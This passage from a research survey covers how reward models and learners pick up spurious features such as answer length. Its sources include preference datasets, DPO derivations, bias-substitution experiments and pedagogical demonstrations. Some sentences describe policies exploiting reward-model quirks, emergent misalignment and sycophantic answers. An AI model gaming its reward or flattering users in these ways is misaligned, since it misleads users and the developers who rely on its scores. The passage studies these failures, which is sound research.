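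Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks to study the same failure when the reward model learns from a fixed set of recordings. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success, even though the water would settle wherever the agent stopped. In the other three, the goal's position or colour follows a pattern in 90% of training environments but can differ in testing.

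Chen and colleagues ran each task with five random seeds. With standard preference learning, the average return in a version of the water task with lava was 8.70, with a standard deviation of 12.83. The spread was large because some runs produced a reward for the real goal and others produced a reward for the spurious one. Inductive bias makes a learner more likely to settle on some aspects than others, but chance in training can still determine which one it learns.

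### Language models given examples of two tasks at once

In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used this to test two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave each model 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one case, every positive film review had the label 1 and every negative restaurant review had the label 0, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. They then tested the models on texts where the features conflicted, such as positive restaurant reviews. Here, a model "prefers" a feature if its answers follow that feature in most conflicts.

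The original model and a version trained further to follow instructions both strongly preferred sentiment to alternatives such as length or final punctuation. They differed on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. When the alternative was whether the text came from a government document or from fiction, the original model relied on the source of the text in 88% of conflicts, and the instruction-trained version in 29%. When the alternative was whether the two sentences shared words, the rates were 70% and 39%. On a dataset of toxic comments, neither version had a clear preference.

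In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) studied the related question of how well learners find the right task as evidence arrives. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, has six tasks arranged in pairs. For example, "The researcher is in the museum" mentions both a human and an indoor place, and either could determine the label. Models and paid human participants labelled up to 20 sentences and saw the correct answer after each. An ideal learner would guess until the examples ruled out one of the tasks, then make no mistakes. Every model fell well short of this, but the best, an instruction-following version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, did significantly better than the human participants.

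People have inductive biases too. In a separate test, participants saw two examples and an instruction with the relevant category blanked out. They were right every time when the hidden category was negation, although they had no way to deduce it. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the word "not" is especially salient to people. A teacher may rely on such a bias without realising that the learner lacks it.

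Brief training can also make a model better at handling ambiguity. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary GPT-3 on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks. It then did as well on the other two tasks as the version trained on human feedback. Fine-tuning on similar prompts without ambiguity brought no improvement.

### What reward models inherit

Developers usually build a chatbot's reward model from a language model already trained on a huge body of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this earlier training affects which answers the reward model scores highly. The researchers had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". Another, which the same developer had built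 from Meta's Llama with the same preference data, gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". The researchers then compared ten leading reward models on 54 prompts. On the 27 that asked for something good, models based on Llama ranked words about achievement and ability higher than models based on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. On the 27 that asked for something bad, such as the worst thing ever, the pattern was reversed.

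To isolate the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from both starting models with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two reward models narrowed early in training, then levelled off without closing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the difference, and even then a gap remained between each of them and a third model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Most labels on chatbot answers presumably have little bearing on whether love is better than freedom, so a reward model's preference between them depends on its starting model.

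A reward model also inherits stylistic preferences from the language model it came from. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by that language model, even after accounting for their training data.

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task leads it to misbehave on many unrelated ones, may be a related case. The model behaves as if it had learned a much broader pattern from the narrow examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular test questions before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would do on those questions afterwards. This suggests that prior training is part of the explanation, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested.

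### Does the simplest aspect win?

Many researchers hold that networks prefer simple features, and experiments on constructed data support this view. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that when several features predict the label perfectly, networks rely only on the simplest. But "simple" has several meanings. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier work used partly artificial data, such as coloured digits, because it lacked a general definition of a feature. For the small networks the paper studies, simplicity means that the output depends on only a few directions in the input.

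Another definition of a simple cue uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) measures a cue by the complexity of the simplest function that predicts the label from it to within a set error. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that networks chose between equally valid cues in a regular order, with colour ahead of orientation. In photographs of faces, ethnicity was an easier cue than age. The paper's explanation is that far more parameter settings represent simple cues than complex ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple cue.

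Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the quantity of data as a factor. They compare a network to a program that compresses the labels as far as possible, counting both the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per label to correct, while the intended rule takes 450 bits and 0.1 bits per label. The shortcut needs fewer bits in total until there are 1,000 examples, after which the intended rule does. If both rules fit the data equally well, though, the shortcut stays 400 bits shorter however many examples there are. This matches CoinRun, where 100,000 levels with the coin in the usual place did not help but a few with the coin elsewhere did. More data can also do harm, because a complex but unreliable cue may then save more bits than it takes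 to describe.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the network. The researchers made an object's feature more available by enlarging the object in the image. Networks sometimes relied on the more available feature even when it predicted the label less well. The change of units in the chatbot example has the same effect.

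*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models lean towards rougher curves than people do when there are few input variables, and towards smoother ones when there are many. Its measure tends to favour rough curves, which may partly explain the first finding. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) looked at parsimony in explanations. Eight worked examples as complex as the test question helped models produce better hypotheses on harder problems, but simpler examples made no significant difference.

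The GPT-3 results count against any definition of simplicity that ignores what the learner has already learned. Checking whether a review ends in an exclamation mark takes one line of code and recognising sentiment takes far more, but GPT-3 still preferred sentiment, presumably because pretraining had made it easy to detect. The claim holds up better as "learners prefer what is easiest for them to use". Researchers would have to measure ease separately from the choice it is supposed to explain, because otherwise the claim is true by definition.

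The tendency to learn the easiest aspect can also help, when that aspect is the intended one. Tien and colleagues tried a fourth robot whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one.

### Do larger models prefer the intended aspect?

Size alone does not reliably help. On AmbiBench, the GPT-3 model curie consistently beat the much larger davinci. Training on human feedback made curie worse and davinci much better, so the good results came from size and feedback training together. Si and colleagues attribute the main differences between their two GPT-3 versions to training, which suggests that scale did not cause the shift away from shallow features.

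In other studies, extra capacity sometimes made the problem worse. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* found that deeper networks relied more on shortcuts, and *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that larger networks often favour simple solutions even though they can represent complex ones. When Tien and colleagues enlarged a reward model, it matched the true reward more closely on data like its training data but less closely in the situations that the resulting policy led to. In the language models that Christian and colleagues compared, the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with model size.

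Shallow cues can still affect newer models that are far more capable than GPT-3. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), whose tests include GPT-5.1, combined several such cues so that all pointed to the same wrong answer. Models did significantly worse than when only one cue was present. Because the instructions were clear, this tests whether models resist misleading cues, not how they choose between two equally valid tasks.

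In Si and colleagues' tests, the default or "intended" feature was the one that the dataset's creators had in mind, such as sentiment for film reviews, but a teacher might equally want to sort reviews by length. The instruction-trained GPT-3 was better at guessing the usual purpose, which made unusual purposes harder to teach. On average, it followed the alternative feature in 30.5% of conflicts, rising to 51.6% after the researchers replaced half of the examples with ones that only the alternative could explain.

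## Which aspect a preference label was about

To check whether a reward model has learned the intended aspect, a developer needs to know which aspect the raters had in mind. This is often unclear with chatbots, because a typical rater picks the better of two answers and gives no reason.

### What raters reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people say they want from a chatbot with the answers they reward. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated how important seven qualities were to them, including factuality, helpfulness, safety and creativity. Each person then held about six conversations, scoring answers to the opening message from up to four language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analyzed 29,347 answers from 21 models. They compared only answers to the same message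 from the same person, so generous raters and easy questions do not distort the results.

Length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey had no question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, after the researchers accounted for its position on the screen, the model that wrote it and eleven other features. Scores were 3.69 points higher for relevance to the message, 1.93 higher for lists and headings, and 2.14 lower for refusals and disclaimers. Cautious wording made almost no difference. Later in the conversations, when people rated two answers from the same model, length was still associated with a 1.84-point increase.

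To test whether stated priorities matched these weights, Chen and colleagues built a text measure for each of the seven qualities. The measure for factuality, for example, was the density of numbers and capitalised words. People who said they cared more about a quality did not reliably give its text measure more weight; the average effect was 0.09 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But when the researchers replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of each model, the effect rose to 0.93, meaning that people who cared about factuality did favour models that others found factual.

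The weak match was therefore partly due to the text measures. The density of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual people thought an answer was, whereas length was related to it. People also thought longer answers covered more viewpoints.

Participants later rated how much each quality had influenced their choice. These ratings closely followed how well they thought the answer did on that quality, but had little association with any measured feature of the text. A rater can therefore sincerely report choosing the most informative answer, even if its length made it seem informative.

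A model that used the same weights for everyone correctly predicted individual choices in 65.8% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding people's stated priorities, or personal weights estimated from their ratings in other conversations, did not detectably improve accuracy. The most useful personal information was written feedback from other conversations, which added 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible model with no personal information added 1.11 points.

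People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but six conversations were too few to estimate one person's weight. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations that included real differences between people gave correlations almost as low, so the low correlation is not evidence that everyone wants the same thing. The participants were also crowdworkers in short sessions with 2023 models whose answers had a length limit, and a long history with one user might reveal more.

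### Is length a spurious feature?

A spurious feature correlates with approval without being a reason for it. Length is sometimes spurious, but some people want longer answers. In their written feedback, about 24% of the PRISM participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and about 7% asked for a shorter one. These figures are rough, because the rules that Chen and colleagues used to detect such requests missed most of the indirect ones and produced some false positives. Still, people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations.

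Length can also be a sign of something else people want, since a longer answer has room for more facts and points of view. The association between length and scores was stronger when the person's message was long and when the topic was controversial. A short answer to such a message probably leaves something out. But an answer can be long because it repeats itself, and a rater in a hurry may mistake the repetition for thoroughness.

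The figure of 5.56 points combines all these cases, and the ratings cannot separate them without pairs of answers that differ only in length.

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious when it should not determine the trained model's behaviour, even if it influences raters. By that definition, the developer has to decide whether a chatbot should favour long answers, and even a perfect account of the raters would not settle the question. The developer can reasonably call length spurious if raters reward it because it looks like effort, but treating it as spurious when a user has asked for more detail means ignoring the request.

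### Describing the aspects behind the labels

Chen and colleagues chose their twelve features in advance, so they could not discover an aspect they had not thought of. Other researchers have developed methods that look for aspects automatically.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) have a language model read pairs of answers with their labels and propose principles that would explain the choices. Their program groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each accounts for the labels. The result is a short list, or constitution, which they score by the percentage of the original labels that a language model reproduces when it follows the list.

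In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyze the answers before using the preference labels. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with a few active features at a time, then learns 32 features that capture recurring differences, with about four active in any pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a check tests whether the description matches the pairs in which the feature is active. A regression then uses the labels to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

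This order separates the preferences a dataset could reveal from those raters expressed. Before paying anyone to label the pairs, a developer can find out, for example, that tone never varies within a pair.

The preferred features differed considerably across seven datasets and sometimes conflicted. On LMArena, a public site where users compare two models, refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while formatting such as headings and bold text raised it by 19. Flippant jokes helped an answer on LMArena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. A developer who mixes these datasets therefore trains on contradictory labels.

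The descriptions achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. One dataset also included raters' written explanations, which the method never used. In 60.4% of cases, the explanation matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

Such a description can mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, for example, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The raters were probably penalising digressions rather than environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, and 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalise sustainability, even in answers to people who ask about it.

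A constitution that favours length may reproduce the labels as well as one that favours correctness, so matching the labels does not prove that a description is right. Movva and colleagues likewise caution that their features may not have caused the raters' choices.

A model also does not necessarily learn every pattern in its training labels. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied a dataset of sentence pairs in which the word "never" often appears when the sentences contradict each other. They edited such cues out of the text while keeping its meaning, then checked whether a trained classifier changed its prediction. Of ten cues that predicted the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar language model, on only six, although both were trained on the same data.

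*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of test to reward models. Its explainer is a language model that reads two answers and proposes a behaviour that might explain why their scores differ. Another model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it, the explanation passes, and the researchers train the explainer to produce more explanations like it.

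For one reward model, 48.44% of the best explainer's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 35.57% of GPT-4o's. More than half of the best explainer's therefore failed, even though they were written to sound plausible. The edits are also imperfect, because a language model that makes an answer more assertive may also change something else.

He and colleagues found six behaviours that raised one reward model's scores without improving the answer, including repeating the same point in other words, restating what the user had said, and writing "you should expect" instead of "you can expect". They then trained the model on pairs in which the worse answer had one of these behaviours. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing the six behaviours.

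These tests show what a reward model responds to, which may differ from what the raters responded to. To find out what influenced the raters, researchers would have to show people the same edited answers.

### Two routes to a spurious weight

Knowing that winning answers tend to be longer is not enough to predict how much weight training will give to length. Moya and colleagues derive that weight for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. For the simple policies they analyse, DPO amounts to fitting Bradley–Terry weights, so the same reasoning applies to a linear reward model.

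Take one intended feature, helpfulness, and one spurious feature, length. For each labelled pair, let d₁ be the winner's helpfulness minus the loser's, and let d₂ be the same difference for length. Training chooses the weights w₁ and w₂ that minimise the average of

−log σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂).

At the minimum, the average of (1 − σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)) × d is zero for both d = d₁ and d = d₂. As long as the differences in reward are small, 1 − σ(z) is close to 1/2 − z/4. Substituting this gives two linear equations:

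a w₁ + c w₂ = 2m₁
c w₁ + b w₂ = 2m₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of d₁ and d₂, a and b are the averages of their squares, and c is the average of their product. Solving for the weight on length gives

w₂ = 2(a m₂ − c m₁) / (ab − c²).

The two terms in the numerator correspond to the two routes. The first, a m₂, is nonzero when winners and losers differ in length on average. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) call this mean spurious bias in *Selective Tie Learning*. In one test, they create it by inserting emojis into pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The safe answer always wins and usually has more emojis, so a policy can learn to produce emojis.

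The second term, c m₁, is nonzero when length differences correlate with helpfulness differences. Moya and colleagues call this correlation leakage, because some of the influence of helpfulness ends up in the weight on length. It can happen even if winners and losers are equally long on average.

The table shows the weights for four cases. In all of them a = b = 1 and m₁ = 0.1, so winners are slightly more helpful on average.

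| Average length difference (m₂) | Link between length and helpfulness (c) | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the second row, length gets a negative weight even though winners are no shorter than losers. If helpful answers tend to be long and tend to win, winners should be longer on average. Since they are not, the best fit includes a penalty on length.

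In the last row the two terms cancel because the average length difference is exactly what the link with helpfulness would produce, m₂ = (c/a)m₁. Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model and care only about helpfulness produce this result. Moya and colleagues allow for such exceptions by stating in their theorem that either route "generically" leads to a nonzero weight.

Because of this exception, a link between length and helpfulness teaches the model to reward length only if the labels also contain information about length that the helpfulness feature does not account for. This can happen in three ways, all of them likely with chatbots: raters may like long answers for their own sake, the way the pairs were constructed may have made the preferred answers longer, or the model may measure helpfulness badly, so that length helps predict what the measure misses.

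More data of the same kind does not correct the weight on length. The quantities m₁, m₂, a, b and c are averages over the whole source of pairs, so a larger sample only makes their estimates more precise. With unlimited data, the weight on length settles at the value in the formula. In the earlier example, the correct answer was always the longer one, so ab = c², the formula divides by zero, and the data do not determine the weights. Here the data do determine them, but the weight on length is wrong.

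Moya and colleagues show that part of a trained policy's shortfall in new situations remains no matter how much of the original data it has, much as Villin and colleagues found for demonstrations. The harm depends roughly on the weight on length multiplied by the change in the average length difference between better and worse answers, so relying on length does no harm if better answers remain longer by the same amount.

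The derivation assumes small differences in reward and known features, but the same pattern appeared in experiments without those conditions. In one, a language model learned to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while spurious features such as lobby size only correlated with quality in the training pairs. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar pairs, 74% when the spurious features no longer predicted quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed. In another experiment, a small neural network was right only about 25% of the time when the correlation was reversed, and training on more of the same data did not improve this. Adding pairs of equally good answers that differed in the spurious features reduced the problem in both experiments.

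Those experiments used artificial data in which the researchers knew which features were spurious. The theory also assumes that changing only a spurious feature would not change people's preferences. Length does not meet that condition when someone has asked for a shorter answer.

### Does removing one wrong aspect leave the right one?

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting a reward model's bias towards one wrong aspect can replace it with a bias towards another. Developers often correct biases one at a time as they notice them, for example by subtracting a length term when a reward model gives too much weight to length. Training still pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly, so once extra length stops raising the score, the policy may exploit a different feature that correlates with approval.

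In the simplest version of the correction, a developer takes a fixed set of answers, the audit data, and finds the weighted sum of features that best approximates the reward model's scores. The developer then subtracts the part due to length. On the audit data, the corrected reward has a length weight of exactly zero, and its other weights are unchanged, so an audit for length bias will pass by construction. But after training, the policy's answers may be quite unlike the audit data, and on those answers the corrected reward may depend on length again, or more heavily on something else.

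Lamparth and colleagues classify the result by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original. They check whether the true reward rose and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the target changed.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
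| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

Overcorrection can occur because the developer subtracts too much or because the feature was partly informative, as length often is. In the second case, rescaling the correction generally will not recover what it removed.

### Why a benchmark cannot tell

Developers usually evaluate a corrected reward model on a benchmark, a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a collection, even one that uses the true reward of every answer in it, can always distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection.

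The proof keeps the benchmark, the reward model, the correction and the true reward the same, and changes only the starting model that the developer trains. It constructs four starting models, one leading to each of the four outcomes. Because the benchmark hasn't changed, every benchmark score is the same in all four cases.

A simple calculation shows how the starting model can make this difference. Suppose the length and confidence of its answers are jointly normal with covariance C, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two. If training rewards high scores but penalises moving far from the starting model, as it usually does, then removing a length weight w₂ changes the trained policy's average confidence by an amount proportional to −w₂C. If the starting model's shorter answers tend to be more confident, C is negative and removing the weight raises average confidence. If length and confidence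 are unrelated, average confidence stays the same. The benchmark consists of other models' answers, so it may not contain any information about C.

The theorem shows that benchmark scores can fail in this way, but not how often they do. It depends on the starting model being free to vary while the benchmark stays fixed, which is realistic because developers use the same public benchmarks to choose reward models for many different starting models.

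A second theorem states that the developer can tell the four outcomes apart by also examining answers from the policies trained before and after the correction, measuring their true reward, and measuring every spurious feature. This nearly restates the definitions, because those measurements define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice as a list of what to measure, but the developer usually has neither a measure of true reward nor a complete list of spurious features.

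### A penalty on length

To see whether substitution occurs in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, with a common type of reinforcement learning. The reward was a score from an existing reward model minus a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word). They did four training runs with no penalty, four with a moderate penalty and four with a strong one.

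| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

In the third row, 0.5 would mean that confidence had no predictive value, and 1 would mean that it was a perfect predictor. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have seen shorter answers with no apparent drawback. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy the same as in the original model, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

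This is bias substitution by the definitions above, since a spurious feature changed and factual accuracy, which stands in for the true reward here, fell. But confidence rose only slightly while accuracy fell a lot, and the experiment does not show that one caused the other. Shorter answers may have lost accuracy because they left out useful intermediate steps, which would make much of the loss a direct effect of the penalty. The experiment also covers only one small model and one reward model.

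Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. When answers to all the questions in a standard set were pooled, the correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, however, the four strongest reward models now gave shorter ones higher rewards, and in three of them the association with length was stronger than before the correction. When the researchers used the corrected models to choose the best of several solutions to mathematics problems, one model's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

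A reward that favours short answers could also favour flattery. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. But in the training experiment, the length penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in to users.

### What published corrections have shown

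Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to establish success as they define it. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the reviewers' own new tests. Twelve reported an improvement in the trained policy but not what happened to the other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the true reward of a trained policy.

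Despite these numbers, many of the corrections may have worked, and a policy that improves overall may be worth having even if another spurious feature changes slightly. But none of the 30 works checked how confident the trained policy sounded, although a length penalty could be expected to make it sound more confident, because hedging takes extra words.

Lamparth and colleagues propose that future researchers test the corrected reward by using it for a short training run or for selecting the best of several answers, and then report the change in true reward. They also propose tracking features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They recommend repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families, because the first theorem shows that the result can depend on the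 starting model.

Under the proposal, researchers would also report the overall scale of the reward before and after the correction. Doubling every reward does not change any rankings, so a benchmark based on rankings will not detect it. But doubling gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which changes the policy that training produces. A correction could therefore appear to help or harm only because it changed the scale.

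These checks take more work than computing a benchmark score, and they are hardest to apply where developers rely most on human judgement. Accuracy can stand in for the true reward on factual questions, but advice and creative writing have no such measure, and using another reward model would introduce that model's own biases. Even if the checks found no problem, they would cover only the features that someone had thought to measure.

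## What a teacher's choice of example conveys

The methods described so far infer the intended aspect from examples without considering why the person chose them. But someone who knows a learner is watching may choose an example for what it will teach. To teach the concept "even number", a teacher could offer 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. A random draw of three even numbers, with repeats allowed, is equally likely to produce either list, but the first would lead most learners to conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

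*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes doing a task from showing it. A person doing a task acts to get a good result, while a person showing it also wants an observer to work out what counts as a good result, and may act differently for that reason. For instance, a cook who is teaching might make a point of washing their hands in full view after touching raw chicken.

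The distinction matters mainly for demonstrations. People who label chatbot answers usually judge pairs that someone else chose, so the choice of pairs carries no information about what the labelers value.

### From doing to showing

Suppose the robot from the earlier example has learned that a person wants to keep the coffee away from the laptop, but not whether the apple matters too. It initially assigns equal probability to two possible rewards, "laptop only" and "laptop and apple". Three equally short paths avoid the laptop, passing the apple at a large, medium or small distance.

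The calculation begins with a model of doing, P_do(d | R), which is the probability that a person with reward R produces demonstration d when nobody needs teaching. This is usually the Boltzmann model. Suppose a person who cares only about the laptop takes each path a third of the time, while a person who also cares about the apple takes the far path 70% of the time, the medium path 30%, and the near path never.

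A literal learner assumes that the person is simply doing the task, and applies Bayes' rule:

P_literal(R | d) = P_do(d | R) P(R) / Σ P_do(d | R′) P(R′)

P(R) is the probability of R before the demonstration, and the sum is over the possible rewards. After seeing the medium path, the literal learner gives "laptop and apple" a probability of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.33) = 0.47.

A teacher anticipates this inference and favours demonstrations that would lead the literal learner to the right reward:

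P_show(d | R) = P_literal(R | d)^α / Σ P_literal(R | d′)^α

This sum runs over the demonstrations the teacher could give. The number α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative ones. A teacher with α = 0 picks at random, and one with a very large α always picks the most informative demonstration. The example uses α = 1.

Finally, a pragmatic learner assumes that the person is teaching. It applies Bayes' rule again, with P_show in place of P_do.

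| Distance from the apple | Doing, laptop only | Doing, laptop and apple | Literal learner's probability that the apple matters | Showing, laptop only | Showing, laptop and apple | Pragmatic learner's probability that the apple matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Small | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |

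The literal learner takes the medium path as slight evidence that the apple doesn't matter. The pragmatic learner concludes that the teacher probably does care about the apple, because an indifferent teacher would probably have gone right past it to make that clear.

The inference works only if the teacher had a choice. If other objects blocked the medium and near paths, everyone would take the far one, and both learners would stay at 0.5.

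### What people do when they show

Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave like the teacher in this model. In their first experiment, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some were only doing the task and earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others were showing it to a partner, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, one direction of approach gave an observer better evidence of the destination than the other. Participants who were showing used that approach in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were only doing the task, even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway.

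The second experiment is closer to aspect selection because the reward depended on features. Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a yellow goal. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. All 60 participants first practised with each of the eight. The researchers then told them which colours were safe and asked them to cross the grid again. All of them earned points, but half also knew that another person would watch their path and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to the participant's bonus.

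Participants who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it visited a wider variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available. They also went back and forth between safe tiles, returning to squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. These detours don't help in reaching the goal, but they reveal which colours are safe. Both groups earned about the same number of points because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. A teacher whose detours take time or spill coffee would have to weigh the value of the lesson against those losses.

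Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which estimated a weight for each colour. Its estimates were closer to the true weights when it learned from people who were showing. The algorithm had no model of teaching, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of demonstrations.

However, the conditions favoured teaching. Participants knew that only colour was in question, and they had just learned the colours' values themselves, so they knew what an observer would be unsure about. By contrast, a person carrying coffee may not realise that a robot is uncertain about the apple.

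### A simulated teacher and learner

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) used artificial agents as both teacher and learner. In the main task, simulated robot arms arrange three coloured blocks into any of 35 configurations. Suppose the green and red blocks are together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. The obvious demonstration, moving blue to green, is ambiguous because the goal could equally be to put blue next to red. Moving green to blue removes the ambiguity.

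The researchers first trained a naive teacher to reach every goal. They trained a second, pedagogical teacher the same way but gave it an extra reward whenever it reached a goal and could correctly infer that goal from its own movements. To test the teachers, they sampled 500 cases in which a single final arrangement could satisfy two different goals. The naive teacher's demonstrations for the two goals achieved the same thing in 64% of cases, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher.

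The learner had to infer the goal of each demonstration and then practise reaching it. The teacher told it whether its inference was right, and the learner kept only the demonstrations whose goals it had inferred correctly. The pragmatic version got an extra reward when it could infer its own goal from its movements. The results below are for 100 demonstrations per goal.

| Teacher and learner | Infers the goal | Reaches the goal | Product of the two |
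|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 0.15 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 0.31 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 0.52 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the gap between the worst and best pairs narrowed to 0.12 (0.70 versus 0.82). Good teaching therefore matters most when there are few demonstrations, although no pair mastered the task with just 10 per goal.

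Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also used a simpler task in which an agent draws two balls from a bucket. Drawing pink and then orange achieves one goal, while drawing orange and then pink achieves that goal and another. When the teachers intended only the first goal, the naive teacher used both orders, but the pedagogical teacher always drew pink first.

Here, a "pragmatic" learner is one that learns to act in ways that make its own goals recognisable, which also helps it recognise the goals of others. This differs from the meaning in the coffee example, because the learner has no model of the teacher and does not infer why the teacher chose one demonstration over another. Most of its advantage appeared even with the naive teacher, so the experiment provides strong evidence that clear demonstrations and this kind of training help, but little evidence about whether it helps to assume that someone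 is teaching.

### Infants and the lamp

Psychologists have looked for a similar inference in infants. In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her do it while holding a blanket around herself with both hands. When the infants were later given the lamp, 69% of the first group pressed it with their heads, compared with 21% of the second.

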